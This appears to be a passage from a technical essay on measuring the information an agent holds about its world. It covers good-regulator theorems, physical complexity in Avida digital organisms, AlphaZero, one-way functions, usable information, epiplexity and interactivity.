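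How well a temperature record compresses does not show whether the temperature is a good one. The record of a room at a constant 350 °F compresses as well as that of a room at a constant 68 °F. Conant and Ashby had the same problem with entropy. Ruffini proposes recording the deviation from the target instead of the temperature, but a constant deviation of 282 degrees is as easy to compress as a constant deviation of zero.

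Other estimators have their own weaknesses. The Block Decomposition Method cuts a record into short blocks and looks up the complexity of each in a table compiled from the outputs of tiny machines. Vitányi's objection that such tables ignore a large hidden constant applies here too. Neural compressors can find patterns that gzip misses, but the compressed file's size does not include the network needed to decompress it. If the network is large, the file's size estimates the record's complexity for someone who already has the network.

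Ruffini also proposes several controls:

- Each measurement with the regulator on should have a matching one with it off, over the same number of steps. The theorem needs the same world in both runs, which is easy in a simulation. In a real house the weather is never the same twice, so an experimenter would need something like two identical rooms side by side.
- Researchers should repeat the comparison over many episodes and use a permutation test, which checks how often randomly swapping the labels "on" and "off" would produce a gap as large as the observed one.
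- They should also test an all-zero regulator and a randomised one, to check that the estimate responds as expected.

The randomised regulator is the most useful of these for detecting a switch. If it sends 1 as its first signal half the time, half of its runs produce a row of zeros, which shows that the regulator needs hardly any information to succeed. The all-zero regulator cannot show this because it is the baseline. Adding regulators that send another constant signal or follow a simple schedule would bring the test closer to a comparison with the best uninformed regulator.

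### A model that the observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues have a theorem that does cover every good regulator, because they change what it means to have a model. An observer first chooses a set of good states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. A regulator is good if the good states include a non-empty collection that the regulator and its environment never leave once they are in it. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every such regulator as having beliefs about its environment, updating them correctly, and always believing that its goal is met.

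Suppose a room warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools by one degree per step while it is off. A thermostat switches the heater off at 24 °C and on at 20 °C, and its sensor detects only these two limits. Once the room is in this range, the heater is either on at 20, 21, 22 or 23 °C, or off at 24, 23, 22 or 21 °C, and each of these eight combinations leads to another of them. The observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 23 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 24 °C.

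These beliefs change as they should. Suppose the heater is on, and after the next step the sensor detects neither limit. Someone who believed the room was between 20 and 23 °C would infer that it is now between 21 and 24 °C, then rule out 24 °C because the sensor would have detected it, leaving 21 to 23 °C. The heater is still on, so the observer still attributes to the thermostat the belief that the room is between 20 and 23 °C. That range is wider than necessary, but it includes every temperature that is still possible. Virgo and colleagues allow a regulator to forget in this way, as long as it never excludes a real possibility.

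The general proof uses the same idea. For each state of the regulator, the observer lists the environment states that occur with it in the collection. Since the collection is closed, every environment state on the current list leads to one on the list for the regulator's next state, as correct updating requires. Since the collection contains only good states, the regulator's goal is met in every state on the current list. Both steps work in reverse, so a regulator is good in the original sense if and only if the observer can interpret it this way.

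The theorem gives no lower bound on shared information by either measure. At a random moment in its cycle, the thermostat's state shares 0.25 bits with the room temperature. The theorem also applies to a doorstop, an example from Virgo and colleagues, which has only one state and so shares no bits with anything. The observer can attribute to the doorstop the unchanging belief that the door is in one of the good states. The regulator that always sends 1 is similar. Any complicated model of the world in such an interpretation is the observer's description of the environment, and the regulator does not need to store any of it.

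Ruffini's claim that a good regulator has an objective and a planner is also an interpretation of this kind. The objective is to make the record simple, and the planner is just the regulator's rule for turning past signals into actions. He grants that every deterministic regulator has such a rule.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that a controller with an internal model, in the sense of control theory, can be interpreted as having beliefs that it updates correctly. Such a controller's beliefs change in the same way whatever it observes, because it receives no error signal while regulation is perfect. The on/off thermostat's beliefs do depend on its sensor, even though the internal model principle does not apply to it.

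Conant and Ashby concluded from their theorem that anyone who designs a regulator must build a model, even if they don't intend to. Virgo and colleagues reject this conclusion for their own theorem, because the model may be as trivial as the doorstop's. They expect a substantial model only where a regulator's success depends on complex feedback between its internal state and its environment, as with a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects one by one.

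## Digital organisms whose programs adapt to their world

Even without a designer, a genome comes to fit the place where its organism lives, so someone who finds a cactus can infer that the climate is dry. To measure this information in bits, Adami and Cerf (2000), in *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences*, define a genome's physical complexity as the algorithmic information it shares with its environment. They estimate it from a population of genomes using Shannon entropy.

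Let s be the genome, |s| its length in bits and e a complete description of the environment. The physical complexity is

C = |s| − K(s|e).

K(s|e) is the number of bits in the genome that remain arbitrary to someone who knows the environment. That person could work out the other bits.

Physical complexity starts from the genome's length, |s|, whereas algorithmic mutual information would start from K(s). Adami and Cerf use the length because they imagine a computer that has no rules of mathematics until it reads e, and so cannot compress anything. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, doubt that such a computer makes sense, since even moving a tape forward by five cells requires numbers. Using the length means that patterns count in full. If an organism needs a stretch of 1,000 identical letters, that stretch contributes 2,000 bits,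 as many as the uniform prior assigned to the best policy in the corridor. Physical complexity therefore exceeds I(s:e) by the number of bits that could be saved by compressing the genome without e.

### Ten sites

Adami and Cerf compare many genomes from the same environment, because a single genome does not show which of its letters matter. In one genome, a letter the organism would die without looks the same as one that has no effect, and a file compressor could find repeated stretches but could not tell them apart. When a letter matters, organisms with a different one in its place leave few descendants, so nearly the whole population has the same letter there. If changing the letter has no effect, mutations accumulate until all letters are about equally common at that position.

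DNA has four letters, so each site can hold up to 2 bits. Suppose a population has a gene with ten sites:

| Sites | Letters in the population | Entropy per site | Information per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | always the same one | 0 | 2 |
| 6 and 7 | two, equally common | 1 | 1 |
| 8 to 10 | all four, equally common | 2 | 0 |

The estimate is the length of the gene minus the summed entropy of its sites, or 20 − 8 = 12 bits. Counting sequences gives the same number. If the sites are independent, 2² × 4³ = 256 of the about a million possible sequences work. That is one in 4,096, and log₂ 4,096 is 12.

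### What the population has to be like

The estimate replaces the average of K(s|e) with H, the entropy of the distribution P of genomes in the population. The average lies between H and H + K(P|e), by the same argument that linked average complexity to entropy, now with e as free input. The replacement is therefore accurate only if a short program could compute P from the environment. If the population's genomes also depend on accidents of history, K(P|e) is large and the estimate can be far too high. Peck and Waxman point out the extreme case, in which all members have the same genome and the estimate equals the genome's full length, even if its letters have nothing to do with the environment.

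Adding up the sites separately also assumes that the sites vary independently, that the sample is large enough to show how common each letter is, and that mutation has had time to randomize the sites that don't matter. The organisms must all live in the same way, too, because a letter needed for one way of life may be useless in another.

### The Avida experiment

*Evolution of Biological Complexity* (Adami, Ofria and Collier, 2000) applied the method to Avida, a system in which computer programs copy themselves and compete for processor time. Each program's genome is its own code, so the method measures the information in the agent program directly, rather than inferring it from behaviour as in the earlier results about barns.

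The population consisted of 3,600 programs on a 60-by-60 grid. Each had exactly 100 instructions from an alphabet of 28, so it could hold at most 481 bits. When a program copied itself, each instruction had a 1% chance of changing. The first program could copy itself, but most of its code was nonsense that could be replaced by useful instructions as the population evolved. The environment supplied numbers, and programs that performed certain computations on them received extra processor time, which let them reproduce faster.

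The researchers compared a program from generation 2,991 with one from 203 generations later, after a major improvement had spread. They made many mutants of each program by changing one to eight instructions at random, and recorded what fraction did at least as well as the original. They then extrapolated from these fractions to changes in all 100 instructions, and so estimated how many programs would do as well.

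By this method, the physical complexity rose from 49.4 to 55.0 instructions, or from about 237 to 264 bits. The published increase is 5.7 instructions, and ignoring interactions between sites would have made it 6.4. These numbers are rough, since the stated uncertainty in the fitted curve shifts each estimate by about two instructions. Counting only mutants that did exactly as well, and not those that did better, reduces the increase to 3.0.

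Throughout the run, the researchers also estimated the information from the living population by adding up the entropies of its sites. This estimate rose as well, but after each improvement it jumped too high and then fell partway back.

In *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra*, Standish reports the criticism that the design heavily favours the accumulation of information by rewarding programs for tasks set from outside. The programs in Avida also do not interact directly, whereas those in Tierra, an older system, provide opportunities for one another. The experiment therefore shows that selection can add information to programs, but it is weak evidence that evolution generally makes organisms more complex.

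### Shared ancestry and small samples

The jumps come from shared ancestry. When one program has a great advantage, its descendants soon replace all the others. They inherit its useless instructions along with the useful ones, so for a while every site looks important. Adami and colleagues therefore recommend waiting until mutation has scrambled the useless sites again, but the next improvement often arrives before then.

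Huang (2005), in *Analyzing Biological Complexity with Digital Organisms*, avoided this problem by constructing the population from a single program. At each site, she tested all 26 instructions of a later version of Avida and measured how well each resulting program reproduced. She then calculated how common each instruction would become once mutation and selection were in balance, and used the entropy of that distribution. The estimate no longer jumps, and it can be made for one organism at a time. But the method changes only one site at a time, and it needs far more tests than anyone could run on a natural organism.

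Small samples also make genomes look too uniform. With only two genomes, the estimated entropy of a site that varies freely averages 0.75 bits instead of 2, because the two letters match a quarter of the time. For the gene with ten sites, the estimated information would average 16.75 bits instead of 12. The error would be much larger if someone measured the entropy of whole genomes. With 3,600 programs, the estimated entropy cannot exceed log 3,600, or 11.8 bits, so at least 469 of the 481 bits would count as information even if all the code were random.

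Statistical corrections can remove much of this bias when the sample is reasonably large. In *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology*, Adami (2011) applied one to a 57-site section of a protein, using 810 rodent and 903 primate sequences. He found about 109 bits of information in the rodents and 110 in the primates, a difference within the margin of error.

### Interactions between sites

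Suppose sites 8 and 9 of the gene must pair when the molecule folds, A with T and C with G. Each site on its own still varies freely, so the estimate remains 12 bits. But the letter at one site now determines the letter at the other, so the true entropy is 6 bits instead of 8, and the gene contains 14 bits of information.

Some of the letters in tRNA, a molecule that cells use to translate genes into proteins, form pairs. Adami and Cerf compared 32 tRNA sequences from a bacterium, leaving out the three letters that identify which amino acid the molecule carries and counting the entropy of each pair only once. The remaining 73 letters could hold 146 bits, of which 58 were entropy and 88 information. Counting each pair once corrects only for the known pairs, and other interactions can make the estimate too high or too low.

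The information in very short self-copying programs can be calculated exactly. In *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations*, Adami and C G (2021) used an exhaustive search of all 5.4 trillion Avida programs with nine instructions, of which 36,171 can copy themselves. That fraction gives an exact information content of about 27 bits, equivalent to 5.77 of the nine instructions. Adding up the information at each site separately gives only a first approximation, which improves as the calculation includes correlations among two, three and more sites.

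The search also confirms Standish's worry that trying out mutations of one program can miss other programs that work equally well. The self-copying programs fall into separate clusters, and any series of single changes from one cluster to another passes through at least one program that cannot copy itself.

Peck and Waxman illustrate a more serious objection with a standard model of evolution. In its most extreme version, all sites interact, so each possible genome has its own random level of fitness. A population starts with a random genome of 5 million letters and adopts any single mutation that improves fitness. After only about 17 improvements, every further mutation lowers fitness and evolution stops. Selection now holds all 5 million sites fixed, so the method gives 10 million bits of information, although nearly all the letters are left over from the random start.

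Peck and Waxman put the true amount at about 24 bits, because about one genome in 15 million is a dead end of this kind and the base-2 logarithm of 15 million is about 24. The definition of physical complexity gives the same answer. Someone who knew the fitness of every genome could list all the dead ends, and writing down a typical genome's position on the list takes about 24 fewer bits than writing down the genome itself. The objection therefore doesn't refute the definition, but the estimate fails because the population's genome depends almost entirely on where it started.

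Adami and Cerf's original description offers a partial remedy, because it requires genomes that have adapted to the environment independently. Populations with different random starts would end up in different dead ends. Across these populations, the letter at each site would vary almost freely, so the estimate would fall to nearly zero. But independent populations may also solve the same problem with different code, and adding up the sites would then count some of the working code as entropy.

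Peck and Waxman prefer to count alternatives directly. If there are Ω possible types of organism and Q of them are at least as fit as the one in question, they assign it about log(Ω/Q) bits. An appendix to the Avida paper describes a similar measure. Such a measure applies to a single organism and changes as soon as the environment does, but calculating it requires knowing how rare that level of fitness is. This is rarely possible for whole genomes, so Peck and Waxman suggest comparing physical traits instead.

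### Where the information comes from

Evolution can accumulate hundreds of bits of information shared between organisms and their environment because the environment affects which organisms reproduce. In a process without access to the environment, computing cannot create shared information, and a random change adds d bits with a probability of only about 2^−d. These limits apply to copying and mutation, but not to selection.

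Suppose four otherwise identical organisms have A, C, G and T at one site, and only the one with G can survive. Mutation supplied all four letters without favouring the right one. When the other three organisms die, the population's genome shares 2 more bits of information with the environment. In general, selecting one of M candidates can add at most about log M bits, which is also how much an observer must subtract after picking the luckiest of M players.

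Adami and colleagues compare this process to Maxwell's demon. Each mutation is like a random measurement of the environment, and selection keeps only the results that help. They therefore argue that in a fixed environment, a large enough asexual population can gain physical complexity but not lose it, as long as complexity is compared after the population has settled following each change.

Selection works through deaths, which limits how fast a population can gain information about its world. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that a population gains at most about 1 bit per generation, if a generation is the time in which the population could double. At that rate, 203 generations could supply 203 bits, far more than the 27 or so that the Avida programs gained. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a similar limit for sexual and asexual species. The physicist David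 MacKay had disputed the limit for sexual species, but Worden replies that MacKay's assumption about how genes combine to determine fitness is unrealistic.

In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) prove a more general limit, which depends on population size and how much fitness varies within the population. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of outcomes from what mutation and chance alone would produce. By this measure, a single bit can be spread over many sites, with selection on each site too weak to fix it. They find that selection accumulates information most efficiently, with the least variation in fitness per bit, when the information is spread in this way.

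Selection also has to continue for the information to last. If the rewards in Avida suddenly changed, much of the code might no longer have any use, but the genomes would stay the same at first, and so would an estimate of the information based on the population. The estimate would fall only as mutations slowly scrambled the instructions that no longer mattered.

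## A game player that starts from the rules alone

The programs in Avida gained information because their environment affected which of them reproduced. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, had no such source of information. In 2017 it started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), practised against itself, and became stronger than the best existing programs. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask where the information in its neural network came from. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training method is also short, but the network has tens of millions of parameters.

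### Why perfect play adds nothing to the rules

A short program called minimax plays chess perfectly. It follows every possible continuation to the end of the game and then works backwards. In each position it picks the move with the best result, assuming the opponent replies as well as possible. If several moves are equally good, it takes the first in alphabetical order. The rules limit the length of a game, so the program always finishes.

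Let r be the rules and π the policy that minimax computes from them. The Kolmogorov complexity K(π|r) is at most a constant, because the same minimax program works for any game of this kind. The Shannon entropy of π given r is zero, because r determines π. By both measures, an observer who knows the rules learns nothing from watching perfect play, while one who doesn't can learn at most the few thousand bits that the rules contain.

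It seems wrong to say that a perfect chess player reveals almost nothing beyond the rules, because a grandmaster who has known the rules since childhood would still learn a great deal from one, including whether White can force a win. Shannon's theory gives every consequence of known facts a probability of 1, however hard it is to work out, and Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Chess has about 10^47 possible positions, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second. At that speed, looking at every position once would take about 4 × 10^34 years, which neither measure counts.

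### The player that training produces

AlphaZero is not a perfect player. Its training involves random choices, so two training runs produce players with different weaknesses.

If all the random numbers come from a generator with a 64-bit seed and the hardware is deterministic, the rules, the training program and the seed determine the finished network. Given the rules and the training program, the network's complexity is at most 64 bits plus a constant, even if its file takes up tens of megabytes. Its Shannon entropy is also at most 64 bits. If the random numbers come from physical noise instead, both can be much larger.

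These bits describe the training run, not the game, because the seed is independent of the rules. If someone modifies a perfect player by tossing a coin for each of 1,000 positions to decide whether it blunders there, the modified player has about 1,000 more bits than the perfect one. So for an observer who knows the rules, only a player's mistakes add to the count, not its skill.

### An action that nobody can read

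Both measures can also count information that an observer has no practical way to extract. A function f is one-way if a fast program can compute f(x) from x, but no fast program can use f(x) to find an input that produces it, except with negligible probability. Suppose the state x is a string of 1,000 coin tosses and the agent's action is a = f(x), where f is one-way and gives a different action for every state. Suppose also that the observer knows exactly how f works.

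Since the action determines the state, I(X;A) is 1,000 bits. The algorithmic value is also about 1,000 bits, because a short program can recover x by trying all 2^1000 strings. By both measures, this action reveals as much as an exact copy of the state would. Unlike the observer in the earlier example of a player who encrypts the hidden string, who lacked a 128-bit key, this observer lacks only the time to search, and could quickly check a guess at x by applying f to it.

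The definition guarantees only that nobody can find the whole state. A function that copies half of x and scrambles the other half can be one-way, although anyone can read 500 bits of x from its output. The existence of one-way functions is an assumption, which *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) describes as widely believed.

Finzi and colleagues tested a function of this kind on neural networks. They used a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At each step, the same rule sets every cell's new value based only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. They used Rule 30, which researchers believe is hard to run backwards. The networks' error fell to the minimum that Shannon's theory allows when they had to predict the row eight steps later, but stayed above the minimum when they had to predict the starting row from the result.

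### A maze from a 128-bit seed

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose the builder of a maze with a million forks tosses a coin 128 times, uses the results as the seed for such a generator, and takes its output as the list of correct turns. A mouse that knows the way runs through the maze without a mistake. The observer knows the generator but not the seed.

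The maze has only 128 bits of Shannon entropy, so the observer learns 128 bits from the run. The algorithmic value is about 128 bits plus a constant for the generator. After somewhat more than 128 forks, usually only one seed still fits, so the remaining forks add almost no information by either measure.

Finding that seed could take 2^128 attempts, or about 3 × 10^38. An observer who can't make that many attempts can predict each later turn no better than a coin toss, and learns about a million bits from the whole run. A limit on computing can therefore raise or lower the number of bits learned. The limited observer learns less than both measures indicate in the one-way example, but almost 8,000 times as much as they indicate in the maze.

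### Limiting the running time

The simplest fix is to count only fast programs. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x and t is usually a polynomial. Unlike K, it is computable.

Kᵗ is still hard to compute in practice. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is "mildly hard-on-average", meaning that, for some polynomial p, every fast algorithm fails to find Kᵗ for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of strings of length n.

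Time-bounded complexity, Kᵗ, doesn't help with the maze. The generator is fast, so Kᵗ is still about 128 bits plus a constant. Kᵗ limits how long a short program can take to run, but not how long it takes to find that program.

For chess, the result depends on whether the time limit applies to the whole table of perfect moves or to each move. The table has about 10^47 entries. A program allowed time polynomial in the table's length can work backwards through all positions, so Kᵗ of the table is small too. To exclude minimax, the limit has to apply to each move. We could ask for the shortest program that finds a perfect move in any position within a minute, but nobody knows how long that program would be.

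Symmetry of information also fails under the time limit. Without a limit, describing x and then a takes as many bits as describing a and then x, up to the usual logarithmic slack. In the one-way example, x takes about 1,000 bits, and a then takes almost none because a fast program computes it from x. In the other order, a also takes about 1,000 bits, but x still needs extra bits. If a 20-bit program could quickly turn a into x, the observer could find x by running all million or so programs of that length and checking each output with f. For a typical x, the number of extra bits must therefore grow faster than any fixed multiple of log n.

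*One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) credits Luc Longpré and Sarah Mocas with proving that symmetry of information fails if one-way functions exist. The number of shared bits then depends on which object we try to predict from the other. The rule that processing cannot add shared information holds only if the processing is fast and we add its running time to the time limit.

### Usable information

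Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, modify Shannon's measure by restricting how an observer can make predictions. They start with a family V of predictors. Each predictor f takes an observation x, or no observation at all, and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise of the best predictor in the family:

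H_V(Y|X) = inf E[log 1/f[x](Y)],

where the infimum is over all f in V. H_V(Y) is the same quantity without an observation, and the usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains all functions, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. V must also let the observer ignore x, so usable information is never negative. It is zero if X and Y are independent.

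For example, suppose a barn has two lamps, each independently on or off with equal probability. The cheese is on the left if the lamps match and on the right if they don't. Shannon's mutual information between the lamps and the cheese's side is 1 bit. If every predictor in V can use only one lamp, the usable information is zero, because a single lamp leaves both sides equally likely. Suppose someone then looks at both lamps and replaces the first with one that is on only when the original two matched. The usable information rises to 1 bit, although the new lamp's state depends only on the original two.

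Usable information therefore violates the data processing rule. Xu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because decrypting a message makes it more useful to a reader even though the encrypted text already determined its content. Usable information is also asymmetric. If V contains the fast predictors, the state in the one-way example gives all 1,000 bits about the action, while the action gives less about the state. In the maze, the mouse's route gives about a million usable bits, because a fast predictor can copy the route but cannot guess it beforehand.

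Like Shannon's measure, usable information needs a probability distribution. If the builder had always intended to use one particular maze, V would include a predictor with that maze built in, and H_V would be zero. Finzi and colleagues also object that the definition limits a predictor's running time but not the time needed to find it. If a fast perfect chess player exists, V contains it, even if finding it would take longer than the age of the universe.

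### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues charge for the length of the predictor as well, and separate what an observer can learn from what remains random. Let X be a random variable, usually an entire dataset. Among all programs that can compute probabilities and draw samples within a time limit T, let P\* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

the length of the program plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length |P\*| is the epiplexity S_T(X), short for "epistemic complexity". The second term, with P\* as the program, is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X).

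The million-fork maze shows how this measure differs from the others. The table compares a version built from a million true coin tosses with one built from the 128-bit seed. Values are in bits and omit additive constants.

| Measure | True coin tosses | 128-bit seed |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 1,000,000 | 128 |
| Kolmogorov complexity | about 1,000,000 | about 128 |
| Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity | about 1,000,000 | about 128 |
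| Time-bounded entropy | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Epiplexity | about 0 | about 0 |

The last two values for the seeded maze follow from a theorem about pseudorandom generators. Suppose a fast program could encode the generator's outputs in noticeably fewer than n bits on average. A test that flags every string with a short code could then distinguish those outputs from true coin tosses, which it would rarely flag because at most one string in 2^d has a code d bits shorter than n. No fast test can do this, so the time-bounded entropy is close to n. A very short program that treats all strings as equally likely already achieves a total of about n bits, which leaves almost nothing for epiplexity. The theorem concerns seeds that grow longer, so applying it to a fixed 128-bit seed is an approximation.

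Epiplexity is high when a computationally limited observer needs a long program to make good predictions. Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero as an example. For an observer with unlimited time, the best description of perfect play is minimax, which is a short program, but for one with realistic time it is a large network that contains a lot of chess knowledge. The computation during training produced the information in that network.

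A small experiment shows a similar effect, although AlphaZero itself was not measured. Neural networks had to predict the state of a rule 54 cellular automaton, which creates patterns that move and collide, 64 steps ahead. At first, networks that predicted the final row directly acquired more structure as their computing budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, networks that wrote out the intermediate rows did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. These networks had probably learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly.

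In another experiment, networks predicted the result of 48 steps under three rules, using 100 million tokens. Rule 15 has a simple inverse and produced little time-bounded entropy or epiplexity. Rule 30 produced as much time-bounded entropy as possible but no measurable epiplexity. Rule 54 produced both. All three rules are equally short to write down, so the length of a program doesn't indicate how much an observer can learn from its output.

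The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained networks of up to 160 million parameters on human chess games, with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. Predicting the position from the moves only requires keeping track of the pieces, while predicting the moves from the position requires working out how the game could have got there. With enough computing power, putting the position first led to higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, networks trained on the two orders solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained with the position first were much better at judging which side had the better position.

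The researchers also compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images. Text had the most epiplexity. Images had the least, and more than 99% of their information was random. This ranking is consistent with the observation that networks trained on text transfer more widely to other tasks, but epiplexity only measures how much structure a network acquires, not whether that structure is useful for a given task.

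These numbers are estimates and depend on the method. The easier method plots a network's prediction error during training and takes the area between the curve and its final value. Its usual justification relies on the symmetry of information, which fails under a time limit. A more rigorous method encodes the network by training a second one to imitate it, and typically gives values several times smaller. The two methods usually rank datasets similarly.

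The mathematical guarantees are much weaker than the experiments suggest. If one-way functions exist, some datasets have an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n, which is only about 20 for a million bits. Finzi and colleagues also prove that time-bounded entropy is not symmetric, because it depends on the order of prediction. For a one-way function, however, the difference is only guaranteed to grow faster than any multiple of log n. Computation can also add information under these measures. For example, a deterministic generator can increase time-bounded entropy from the length of its seed to nearly the length of its output.

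Epiplexity describes data, so it has to be adapted before it can be applied to an agent. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses the word for the environmental structure encoded in an agent's internal state. When a benchmark specifies that structure as a variable, this is Shannon mutual information. Otherwise, the paper uses program length under a computing limit.

### Information as time saved

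Another approach is to measure what an agent has learned by how much faster it solves problems as a result. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025, published in *Entropy* in 2026), Achille and Soatto consider tasks for which someone can check any proposed solution. An agent can solve such a task without having learned anything, by trying all possible solutions, so training only saves time. In chess, for example, it could search through all the moves.

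Suppose an agent searches by guessing, and gives a solution h that takes T(h) steps a probability of ν(h). A good search procedure then finds it in about T(h)/ν(h) steps. After training on data D, the probability rises to ν(h|D), so the search becomes faster by a factor of ν(h|D)/ν(h). Taking logarithms gives

log speed-up = log 1/ν(h) − log 1/ν(h|D).

The right-hand side is the number of bits that the data save in describing the solution. Achille and Soatto call it algorithmic mutual information relative to the model ν. If the data save 10 bits, for example, the search is 1,024 times as fast. The equation follows almost directly from how Achille and Soatto define search time.

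By the same reasoning, an agent's speed can be evidence of what it learned in training. If an untrained search would take 2^60 steps and the agent needs only 2^40, its training must have supplied at least 20 bits about the solution. An observer who sees only the correct answer cannot infer this, because an agent with enough time could have found the answer by brute force. Achille and Soatto therefore warn that an agent able to use a very large amount of computation may get perfect results while learning less. But to use this argument, an observer needs to know how long the untrained search would have taken.

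For an ideal model, ν(h) is about 2^−K(h), and the saving becomes the ordinary algorithmic mutual information I(h:D). Achille and Soatto use this as a guide to the best possible speed-up. They also show that the logarithm of the speed-up cannot exceed K(q), the complexity of the process q that generates the data, apart from the usual slack. A simple source can therefore provide only a limited speed-up, however much data it produces.

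AlphaZero shows why the ideal version does not solve the original problem. Given the rules and the training program, the only new information in the games it plays against itself is the random seed. The ideal model would already give perfect play a high probability, so training would hardly speed up the search. But nobody can compute that model's probabilities, and the formula for search time doesn't count the time this would take. Using a real network's probabilities avoids this problem. If training raises the probability a network gives a good move from one in 1,000 to one in two, the network has gained about 9 bits of information about that move.

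### An agent inside its world

Speed also matters because an agent's computer is part of the world it acts in. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models an agent as a finite machine that its environment simulates. The paper's example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells whose simple rules are enough to run any program. A finite part of the grid could contain an agent, and the surrounding cells would provide its inputs and receive its outputs.

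They measure how well the agent adapts by its interactivity,

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour),

where behaviour includes both inputs and outputs over a fixed number of steps. This is high only if the future is complex on its own but simple for someone who knows the past. It is essentially the algorithmic mutual information between the agent's past and its future. The environment itself serves as the universal computer for measuring complexity, so the observer doesn't have to choose one.

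Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's maximum interactivity depends on its capacity. They present the link between interactivity and adaptation as a philosophical thesis, and it has an obvious difficulty. A mouse that takes a random route of 1,000 turns one day and repeats it the next has an interactivity of about 1,000 bits on the second day. It needs enough memory to store the route, but it hasn't adapted to anything.

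Interactivity also ignores computing time. If two minimax players play each other, the rules determine all their moves, so both complexities are small and the interactivity is close to zero. AlphaZero's training would have low interactivity for the same reason if the random seed were short.

Since K is not computable, the researchers replace it in practice with the errors of a predictor inside the agent. They compare a predictor that keeps learning with a copy that has stopped learning, and reward the agent for behaviour that only the first can predict well. If the agent stops learning, the two predictors are the same and it gets no reward. This version does depend on what a limited agent can compute.

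In the experiment, the agent observed only its own actions. Agents whose policy was a deep linear network sustained their interactivity, and deeper networks achieved more of it. Interactivity collapsed when the policy was a standard nonlinear network. Because the agent had no outside world to observe, the experiment tests its ability to keep learning, not how much it knows about an environment.
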